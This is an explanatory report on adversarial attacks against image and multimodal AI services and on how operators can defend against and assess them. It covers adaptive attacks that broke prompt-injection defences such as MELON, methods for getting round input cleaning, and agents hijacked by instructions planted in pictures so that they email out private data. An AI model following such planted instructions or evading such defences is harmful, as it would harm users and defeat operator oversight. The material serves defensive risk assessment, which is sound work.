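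An operator can estimate an upper limit on how often attacks succeed on its own service by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If careful reviewers find no successful attacks among 3,000 accepted uploads, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. On a service that accepts a million uploads a day, that could still mean several hundred successful attacks, so a busy operator needs a larger sample or one that concentrates on the uploads most likely to cause harm.

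## What defences achieve and what they cost

After more than ten years of research, only one method reliably makes image classifiers harder to fool. It requires a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and many attacks still succeed against it. Most other defences that change the model or clean its input failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Operators can often achieve more by limiting what an attacker learns from the system and what the system can do after a mistake.

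### Training on attacked pictures

The method is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it learns and teaching it the right answers to the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a perturbation that changes no value by more than epsilon. L is the loss and E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. If the loss were low for every allowed perturbation, none of them could fool the model.

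Nobody can find the exact worst-case perturbation for a large network, so the software approximates it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of pictures, it computes perturbations against the current model, then updates the model on the perturbed pictures. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several pictures and reached nearly the same loss every time, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack seldom misses a much stronger perturbation. Training against a weak attack is not enough. Networks trained at a large epsilon against the single-step attack learned to resist only that attack and still failed against projected gradient descent.

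After normal training, their network correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. After adversarial training at an epsilon of 8/255, it correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones. A normally trained network would get almost none of the attacked pictures right.

Results have improved since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue that tests every entry with the same set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.3% on attacked ones, so an attacker can still make it fail on about one picture in four. The catalogue's CIFAR-10 entries run only to 2024. The averages are much lower:

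| Test | Epsilon | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost compared with a similar normal model | Accuracy lost compared with the best normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (98 models) | 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 8 points | 12 points |
| CIFAR-100 (38 models) | 8/255 | 67% | 32% | 17 points | 29 points |
| ImageNet (30 models) | 4/255 | 73% | 47% | 9 points | 18 points |

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is closest to what a real service receives, but its models are tested against changes only half as large as those used for CIFAR-10. Bunzel reports robust accuracy of 26% to 64% for these models. The 64% needs checking, because the corresponding range for CIFAR-10 contradicts the main text.

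In the last two columns, the comparison with a similar model isolates the effect of the training. For about half of the 186 models, though, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The comparison with the best normal model is closer to an operator's real choice, since an operator who doesn't need robustness can pick any model.

Training also takes much more computing. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten attack steps make each training update take nine times as much computing. Raff and colleagues put the total increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times. The attack steps account for only part of that increase, because robust models also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues made their network's layers ten times as wide,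 which multiplies the computing by up to 100. They found that small networks sometimes learned only to give every picture the same label.

More computing power will probably not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million generated pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy. They predicted from the results of many smaller models that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right. The attack had changed the rest of these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the realistic ceiling on this test is nearer 90% than 100%.

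Training for longer can make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an effect called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. To avoid the decline, an operator can keep a copy of the model from the peak. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Communications of the ACM* that his group had prevented it by no longer treating the attacker's gain as exactly the model's loss. The resulting models were about as robust as those from the usual method, so the main benefit is easier training.

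Adversarial training may help more against transfer attacks. When Mądry and colleagues computed perturbations on a normally trained copy of their network, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Perturbations from a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. An attacker without the target's parameters can therefore do better by adversarially training a surrogate, but also needs the compute to train it.

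Multimodal models have no comparable score. All the RobustBench tests that Bunzel used are for classifiers, where only one label is right. A model that writes text can fail in many more ways, and an attacker may care about only one of them. Robey also considers adversarial training harder for generative models because they are large and complex, and because it often needs hardware that only some companies have. The transfer attacks described earlier still succeed on current commercial models, which suggests that the developers of those models haven't solved the problem.

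Even a perfect score would show only that a model resists changes within epsilon, not that it resists cropped logos, deepfakes or written instructions. Safer resizing and isolated decoders, described earlier, protect against attacks on the steps before the model. Whether robust training is worth its drawbacks depends mainly on how common attacks are and how much harm they do.

### A guarantee for very small changes

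Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add random noise to many copies of a picture, and return the class that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability p, no perturbation smaller than

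R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. To measure a perturbation, one squares the change to each value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof asks how badly a perturbation δ could affect any classifier that gives the top class with probability p. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does most damage if the boundary between the classes is flat and lies at right angles to δ, and in that case the probability of the top class falls to

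Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ )

A δ of size 0.3 can lower the top class's probability from 90% to 75%, so that class still wins. The probability falls to 50%, where the class could lose, when the size of δ equals R. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for classifiers of any size or design.

But the radius is small compared with the changes made by the attacks described so far. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 19 times the certified radius. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the picture would move each value by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Certifying a distance of 12.2 with p still at 0.9 would require a σ of about 9.5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1 on the scale used for σ, so noise that strong would hide the picture.

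On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, but the noise reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 44%. An attack might still fail on some pictures without a certificate, because the guarantee is calculated for the worst possible classifier and the real one may be better. Cohen and colleagues also proved that certifying a larger radius would require more information about the model than its class probabilities.

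The software can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates p by running the classifier on many noisy copies, which takes a lot of computation. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a certified radius of 1.2 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.9. Few services could run the classifier even 1,000 times per upload. An attacker who uploads a file also has no reason to keep changes to it within the certified radius.

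### Cleaning the input

A defence that needs much less computation is to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation often lies, and many services already compress uploads. Purification uses a generative model to replace the picture with a similar one that looks more like ordinary pictures.

Such methods stop some attacks that ignore them, though compression reduced the success rate of the guard-model attack described earlier by only a few percentage points. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can account for it when computing the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient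 useless to the attacker, without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so the gradient through it doesn't show the attacker how to change the picture, as with the sound codes in the AudioHijack tests. But because the compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the compression normally, compute the gradient of the loss at the compressed picture, and apply it to the original as if the compression had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the defence changes the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions, as in the attacks on printed objects described earlier.

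With these two techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated five defences that transform pictures, for example by cropping or compressing them. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in its developers' tests, but the new attack reduced that to zero. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under attack and considered a stronger attack computationally impossible, but accuracy again fell to zero. Accuracy with PixelDefend, a purification method, dropped from a claimed 46% to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model gave no further protection. The attacks did not disprove the claims made for two defences, both of them forms of adversarial training.

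These attacks required the model's parameters, so cleaning may still hinder an attacker who doesn't have the parameters or know the settings. Newer purification methods can use much better image generators than those of 2018, but the methods need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them.

### Detecting attacks among ordinary uploads

An operator can also try to detect attacks without altering the picture, but attacks are rare, so most alarms can be false. Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of innocent files. It will flag 900 attacks and about 100,000 innocent files, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. For even half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one innocent file in 11,000.

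Test results can make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, where attacks may be much rarer. In testing, 98% of alarms from the AudioHijack detector described earlier were correct, but that figure depends on how many of the test recordings were altered. If half were, the detector gave false alarms on about 1.9% of normal recordings. At that rate, on a service where one recording in 10,000 is an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

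*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlowGuard, a detector for multimodal models. FlowGuard runs the model on the user's text alone, on the picture with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and on the text and picture together. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of each answer. Four numbers summarise how far the combined prediction departs from each separate one, how well the separate ones agree, and whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain. FlowGuard learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 ordinary pairs of pictures and questions, and flags inputs that fall outside it.

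Yeon and colleagues report that FlowGuard cut the success rate of attacks it had not been trained on from more than 90% to less than 15%, while reducing the model's usefulness on harmless requests by less than 3%. A detector trained on examples of one attack did well against that attack but failed on others, which is a good reason to train detectors only on normal traffic. FlowGuard needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. If all of the 3% came from refused requests, a service with a million requests a day could wrongly refuse up to 30,000 of them.

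An attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it. Someone who knows how FlowGuard works could search for a picture that hijacks the model while keeping the four numbers normal. The experiments also concerned users trying to get harmful answers, so they provide less evidence about instructions that a stranger plants in a picture.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

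An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. The importance of such attacks became clear again when researchers began to defend language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop forbidden requests and planted instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, often after trying only a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

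They used several methods, including automated rewriting of the kind used in Repeat-After-Me. The table gives some of the results:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of planted instructions | 96% |
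| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of forbidden requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76% |

By contrast, fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences.

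Attackers had more success against the MELON defence when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise the outside content. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the content as containing an instruction. Attackers who knew this added a sentence telling the model to ignore the instruction when summarising. The second run then no longer produced the matching tool call, and the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

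Nasr and colleagues also held an attack contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively solved every task. A developer who tests a defence only with automated attacks can therefore overestimate how well it works.

All these attacks used text, so the percentages don't carry over directly to pictures or sound. The lesson about testing probably still applies, because image defences have a very similar history and because the automated rewriting in Repeat-After-Me similarly raised success rates for written instructions in pictures.

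An operator can check a seller's test results for several signs, listed by Athalye and colleagues, that the test was too weak. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the parameters should do better than one who doesn't. Larger changes should succeed more often, and with no limit on the change an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If the results don't follow this pattern, the attack probably failed for some accidental reason, and a better one may work.

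Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. An operator also cares how much effort it takes to break. A defence that fails after 500 attempts gives almost no protection if the attacker can make them on a private copy of the model, but it is quite useful if each attempt needs a post from a real account. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

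### Making the search slower

Monitoring for related queries is meant to catch attackers who refine a file by submitting it repeatedly. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each recent upload and looks for long runs of nearly identical files. This doesn't help against a transfer attack, which can succeed with the first file, or against a planted picture that the attacker tested elsewhere.

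The right threshold depends on the attack. Suppose the service blocks an account after 50 similar uploads. The score-based attack described earlier took a median of 11,550 queries, which would require 231 accounts, but Square Attack averaged only 73 queries and could use just two. Comparing uploads across all accounts removes the advantage of using many accounts, but takes more storage and computing. A much lower threshold would stop more attacks, but it would also block a photographer who uploads 30 shots of the same scene or someone who keeps retrying after a mistaken refusal. The service also has to keep information about users' pictures for longer, which some users will reasonably dislike.

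Limiting feedback makes each query less useful to an attacker. Hiding the scores raised the median number of queries for that score-based attack from 11,550 to 2.7 million. An operator can also delay decisions or avoid saying which rule a post broke, but honest users find it hard to appeal against a decision without knowing the reason. A sensible compromise is to hide numerical scores but still tell users which rule applied.

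### Adding a different check

Robey describes the common practice of combining defences as a Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes but another layer covers them. This works only if the layers miss different attacks. If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and are independent, 4% of attacks pass both. If 80% of the attacks that pass the first check also pass the second, 16% pass both.

The study of pornographic advertising described earlier suggests that image detectors often miss the same pictures. Each of its four detectors missed between 60% and 72% of the altered pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, at most about a quarter of the pictures would have passed all four, but 35.6% did. Nasr and colleagues also found that their attacks still worked against several text detectors combined.

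A second check is therefore more useful if it relies on something other than the picture, such as the registered devices and account histories described earlier. But these checks make extra work for honest people, such as customers with new phones or new members with no history.

Human reviewers can also catch some attacks. They can recognise a blurred logo or see that a perturbed picture still shows what it showed before. They do less well against a convincing deepfake, and they will miss a scaling attack unless the software also shows them the smaller picture that the model received. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also misjudge some perturbed pictures, although the test used very small pictures and attacks on an unusually robust model.

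The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. At 20 seconds each, the 100,900 files flagged in the earlier example would take about 560 hours to review, or one eight-hour day for 70 people. Users also wait longer for a decision, and strangers look at their private pictures. Most operators will have to reserve review for cases where a mistake would do serious harm, such as closing an account over a suspected crime.

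### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

The operator of an assistant with tools can require the user's confirmation before the assistant takes an action. This can stop a planted instruction from sending email or spending money even when the model has followed it. Ordinary software should enforce the rule, because an attack can override a model's tendency to ask, as the 59% success rate of AudioHijack's calendar attack on Voxtral-Mini shows. The software should also write the confirmation message and show the real recipient and contents, since a hijacked model could describe the action as harmless.

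Every confirmation request interrupts the user, and people who have to approve 50 harmless actions a day soon stop reading the requests. Confirmation therefore works best when it is limited to a few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file to a new address, and isn't required for actions like reading a web page.

A stronger measure is to keep untrusted content away from powerful tools. Suppose a company wants an assistant to pay invoices that arrive as pictures. One model, with no tools, reads the picture and fills in a form with the supplier, the amount and the date. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and that the supplier is on an approved list. A second model, which can make payments, receives only the completed form. If the picture contains an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, that instruction cannot reach the second model. The attacker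 can still make the first model read the wrong amount, so large payments need another check.

The operator can also restrict an agent's permissions during a task. Once the agent has opened an outside picture, the software can block its access to private files, or stop it from sending anything out, until the task ends. Blocking email alone may not be enough, because an agent that can open web pages can leak data by putting it in the address it requests.

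These restrictions keep working even if the attacker controls everything the model writes, so a better attack on the model doesn't defeat them. But they rule out some useful tasks. For example, an assistant that never follows instructions in images can't carry out a handwritten to-do list that a user has photographed. The operator has to refuse such requests, ask the user to confirm each action, or accept the risk.

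## How to assess the risk of a particular pipeline

Most defences cost money or inconvenience honest users, so an operator has to decide which attacks on its system are worth preventing. To decide, it can map the pipeline, list what each output can cause, name the likely attackers, test the system against them and estimate the losses. It can then choose defences, record the risk that remains, and repeat the work whenever something changes. The invented video-sharing service, whose agent can remove posts, lock accounts and send email, illustrates these steps.

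Raff and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations at high risk catalogue the plausible attacks on each model, make the most exposed models more robust, and reduce other risks by changing procedures. But in a sample of 28 companies that they cite, only six were prepared to assign staff to building robust models.

### Mapping the pipeline and its outputs

The map starts with every place where outside material can enter. On the video service, members upload videos and may also add thumbnails, subtitle files and profile pictures, or attach screenshots when they appeal a removal. The operator follows each type of file through to the final action and notes which software handles it, what that software discards, and what the next stage assumes about the result. The operator should save what the model receives and compare it with what a viewer sees, because attacks on scaling and frame sampling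 depend on the difference. The map should also show where copies go, including clips kept for training.

Mapping the pipeline often reveals functions the operator can switch off. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, and gives the example of a multimodal model used for only one type of input. If the video service's model can take sound directly but the service sends it only a transcript, the operator should disable the sound input.

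For each output, the operator then writes down the worst result an error could have, who would suffer, and whether anyone could undo it. Viewers see a wrongly approved clip until someone reports it. Staff can unlock a wrongly locked account, but its owner may have lost a week's income. Nobody can recall an email that contains another member's address. Damage can also spread from one victim to the next. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes an email that instructs a model to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The video service's agent could spread an attack similarly if it could write freely to any member.

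The list should include losses that fall on viewers and creators, even if the operator never has to pay for them. Otherwise the operator will spend too little on preventing harm to other people.

### Naming the attackers

For each harmful output, the operator asks who would want it, what access they have, and how else they could get it. A spammer wants forbidden clips approved, has plenty of accounts and can see which posts stay up. A rival who wants a creator's video removed can file false complaints instead of altering media. A thief who wants a member's details may find it easier to phish that member. Easier alternatives like these make an attack on the model less likely, but if the service gets better at rejecting false complaints, the rival may turn to altered media.

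As a starting point for judging likelihood, Raff and colleagues combined three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and rated each combination for an average company. They rated evasion realistic when the attacker knows little or part of how the model works, but impractical when the attacker knows everything. Their all-knowing attacker also has the training data, so they have probably already broken into the company and could do damage more easily in other ways. Raff and colleagues considered most attacks that extract training data or copy a model solvable, partly through differential privacy, which adds randomness to hide individual records. They rated poisoning unrealistic or impractical.

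These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and two of them fit media pipelines poorly. If an operator runs a public model unchanged, any attacker can get its parameters without a break-in. Poisoning can also be cheap, as the study of expired web domains described earlier showed. An operator can use the same grid, but should rate the risks for its own pipeline.

### Testing the whole pipeline

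Testers should upload files the same way members do and judge an attack's success by what the service does. Sending pixel values straight to the model can overstate the risk, because compression may spoil a perturbation that worked on the model alone. It can also understate the risk, because frame sampling may let a forbidden clip through without any perturbation. To test the email tool, the operator can create a fictitious member and check whether that member's details reach an outside mailbox.

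The attacks should be adapted to the system's defences, so testers need to know how those defences work. They can use unlimited attempts on a private copy of the system to find out whether an attack exists, and new accounts on the public service to find out how much work it takes and whether anyone notices. Known attackers have mostly used cropping, blurring and other crude changes, so testers should try those before computing adversarial ones. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A published score can't replace these tests, because the 2025 taxonomy found no reliable benchmarks for judging defences, according to SC Media.

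An operator also needs to know how often an attack succeeds over as many attempts as the attacker can make. Turning round the earlier formula for repeated attempts shows how many that takes. To reach an overall chance of q when each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, the attacker needs

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − s)

attempts. At 1% per attempt, that is 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance.

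The same formula shows how much a successful test of a defence can prove. If testers make 299 attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

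Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose one altered file in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a failed file and has to make new ones. Testers can tell the two cases apart by submitting each file several times.

### Estimating the losses

The expected daily loss from an attack is the number of attempts per day, multiplied by the share that succeed and the loss from each success. The table applies this to the video service, which receives a million uploads a day. All the numbers are illustrative.

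| What the attacker achieves | Easier way to do similar harm | Attempts per day | Success per attempt | Loss per success | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a forbidden clip approved | Post it on a less strict service | 2,000 | 30% | $5 | $3,000 |
| Gets a rival's video removed | File false complaints | 20 | 10% | $200 | $400 |
| Makes the agent email out members' details | Send members phishing emails | 50 | 0.2% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
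| Takes over a server with a malformed file | Trick an employee into giving access | 10 | 0.01% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Uses up a server's memory | Flood the service with ordinary requests | 5 | 20% | $300 | $300 |

The most frequent attack gets 600 of spammers' forbidden clips approved every day, but it costs less than one hijacking of the agent every ten days. Few attempts to hijack the agent succeed, but at 50 attempts a day, the chance of at least one success in a month is 95%.

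An average doesn't show how bad a rare attack would be. The server takeover costs $2,000 a day on average, but in practice nothing would happen for about three years and then the service would lose $2 million. A small company might not survive that, so it could sensibly pay more than $2,000 a day to prevent it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

The operator can measure success rates through testing and estimate many of the losses from past incidents. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because there is little public evidence on how often attacks occur, though the random checks described earlier give an upper limit for successful attacks on the operator's own service. If the operator is still unsure of a figure, it should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate and see whether its decision changes.

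### When a robust model is worth it

Raff and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether to replace an ordinary model with a more robust but less accurate one. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A on ordinary inputs, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cn and a successful attack costs ca. If every attack succeeds, the average cost per input is

cn(1 − p)(1 − A) + ca·p

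The robust model's accuracy is lower by z, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. Raff and colleagues apply that rate to attacks as well as ordinary inputs, which gives an average cost of

cn(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ca·p(1 − A + z)

Subtracting the second cost from the first shows how much the robust model saves:

ca·p·A − z(cn(1 − p) + ca·p)

This is positive, and the robust model therefore pays, if

z < ca·p·A / (cn(1 − p) + ca·p)

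A model that is 95% accurate might receive one attack in every 100 inputs. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, a robust model can give up at most 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, of accuracy before it does more harm than the original, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points.

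An error can cost much more when an attacker causes it than when it happens by accident. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate.

These limits leave out the expense of training the robust model. Suppose it costs D more to train and handles N inputs before the operator replaces it. If both kinds of error cost the same amount c, it pays only if

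c > D / (N(pA − z))

and pA is larger than z. (Raff and colleagues print a minus sign in one step where a plus belongs, but their result agrees with the correct sign.) For example, suppose the extra training costs $1 million, the model handles 90 million uploads over three months, and it loses half a percentage point of accuracy. With A at 0.95 and p at 0.01, each error would have to cost more than about $2.47. If the model lost a full point, no cost per error would be high enough, because the extra ordinary errors would outweigh the attacks it stopped.

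Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model. They also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because the limit on z rises with A, the ordinary model's accuracy.

### What happens when the rule's assumptions fail

The rule assumes that a robust model classifies attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, but published robust models do much worse on attacked inputs. In the RobustBench results described earlier, the average robust model for ImageNet correctly classified 73% of ordinary pictures but only 47% of attacked ones. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was also 9 percentage points lower than that of a similar normal model.

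An operator can correct for this by using g, the measured fall in the attacks' success rate. Each input then saves ca·p·g on average and costs cn(1 − p)z in extra ordinary errors, so the robust model pays if

z < ca·p·g / (cn(1 − p))

If one input in 100 is an attack and robust training lowers accuracy by 9 points, the robust model is the better choice under the original rule once a successful attack does about 12 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If robust training instead lowers the attacks' success rate from 100% to 53%, as the ImageNet average suggests, the threshold is 19 times. If half of the attackers crop or cover their pictures, and the training doesn't help against that, the threshold rises to 38 times.

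The rule also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which makes the robust model look better than it is. If only 30% of attacks succeed against the ordinary model, even a perfect replacement can't lower the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

The hardest assumption to correct is that p stays the same, because attackers respond to what works. Against a model that stops 47% of attacks, a spammer who can make four independent attempts still gets through 95% of the time, so the operator receives more attacks and stops few spammers. But if every attempt needs a new account that costs money, a lower success rate may make the attack unprofitable, and p may fall nearly to zero, a benefit the rule leaves out. Attackers can also leave a weakness unused for years, then exploit it widely within days of its publication. An operator should therefore try several values of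 p, including one for the week after a weakness in its model becomes public.

### Choosing measures

The corrected rule works for any defence if z stands for all the additional ordinary errors it causes, such as false alarms. With D now standing for the measure's cost per input, it is worth adopting if

ca·p·g > cn(1 − p)z + D

On the video service, 2,000 of a million uploads are attempts to get a forbidden clip approved, so p is 0.2%. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $3 to fix. A robust model might lower the spammers' success rate only from 30% to 25%, because most of them crop pictures or hide clips between sampled frames. That would save $500 a day, while each percentage point of accuracy lost would cost about $30,000 a day. A model that stopped all these attacks would save $3,000 a day, so it would lose money overall if its accuracy fell by more than 0.1 points.

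Other measures are much better value. The figures in this table are also illustrative:

| Attack | Measure | Cost of measure per day | Loss per day before | Loss per day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden clip approved | Sample more frames, at random times | $1,100 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Rival's video removed | None beyond the existing appeals desk | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Members' details emailed | Let the agent send only fixed messages, and only to the uploader | $100 | $5,000 | $50 |
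| Server taken over | Decode files in an isolated process | $200 | $2,000 | $50 |
| Memory used up | Limit size and length on every route | $20 | $300 | $30 |
| Total | | $1,420 | $10,700 | $1,730 |

Sampling more frames causes 100 extra wrong removals a day, which add $300 to its daily cost. It pays for itself only if spammers make at least about 1,200 attempts a day, so the operator needs a fairly accurate estimate of the number of attacks. Restricting the agent's email would be worthwhile even if attacks on the agent succeeded 40 times less often than the operator thinks, so a rough estimate of their success rate is enough.

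Raff and colleagues also suggest several measures that don't involve a better model. A service can require a credit card or a cryptographic key to sign up, which makes each new account more expensive for an attacker but also turns away some honest people. It can look for behaviour that doesn't fit a customer, such as a user in France querying a translation service in many language pairs that don't include French. It can also retrain its model every few months, so that altered files that worked on the old version may fail on the new one, though this isn't guaranteed because patterns that models share can survive retraining.

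The operator may have no basis for estimating the risk of attacks on its stored training clips, but it can still make those attacks harder. Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each item together with its label, so that changing either one later invalidates the signature. A signature doesn't detect a clip that was already malicious when it arrived. To guard against such clips, the operator can have several people label each clip independently and keep older versions of the dataset to go back to.

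### Recording what remains and repeating the work

For each attack, the record should give the estimates and their sources, the chosen measure, the loss that remains, who accepted it, and what would change the decision. On the video service, someone with authority would have to accept about 240 forbidden clips and two wrongful removals a day. Recording these numbers makes it harder to call the service simply "secure".

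ETSI's standard acknowledges that AI systems will still carry higher risk after operators apply controls. It requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to pass that information on to users.

An assessment goes out of date when the operator changes the model, connects a new tool, accepts a new file format or updates a decoder. The standard requires a new threat review whenever someone adds or changes a setting, and recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs new security tests. This is especially important for operators that rent a model from another company, because resistance to attack can fall from one version to the next. An operator can keep a collection of files that once worked as attacks and submit them after every update. Any file that works again reveals a problem, but even if they all fail, testers still need to look for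 new attacks.

### What standards and laws require

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for naming attackers and attacks, because it classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. NIST published the current edition in March 2025, uploaded a corrected copy in April, and in June announced another error to fix in a later revision. This edition added material on agents, risk management and the theoretical limits of robust models. Vassilev told SC Media that the discussion of limits should lead people to look for other ways to protect their systems.

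NIST is also preparing guidance on which security work to do first. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft that gives security outcomes a priority from 1 to 3 for organisations that use AI. NIST accepted comments on the draft until the end of January 2026.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques, case studies and countermeasures. Operators can use it to find attacks they have overlooked, and ETSI lists the ATLAS countermeasures as a reference for five of the standard's 13 principles. But ATLAS imposes no requirements, and an entry doesn't show that an attack is common or that criminals have used it.

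ETSI's standard EN 304 223 comes closest to a checklist. Anyone who claims to follow it must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, give them only the permissions they need on other systems, and control access through any interface offered to customers, for example by limiting query rates. It doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how often an attack may succeed, so two operators with very different levels of protection could both claim to comply. Its examples for threat modelling are poisoning and two attacks that reveal training data, so an operator that handles outside media should add altered inputs and planted instructions to its own list.

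ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard isn't a law, and its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. Following the standard therefore may not satisfy the EU's AI Act.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the article doesn't require adversarial training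 or any other particular method. A written assessment with tests and reasons would help a company explain its choice of measures.

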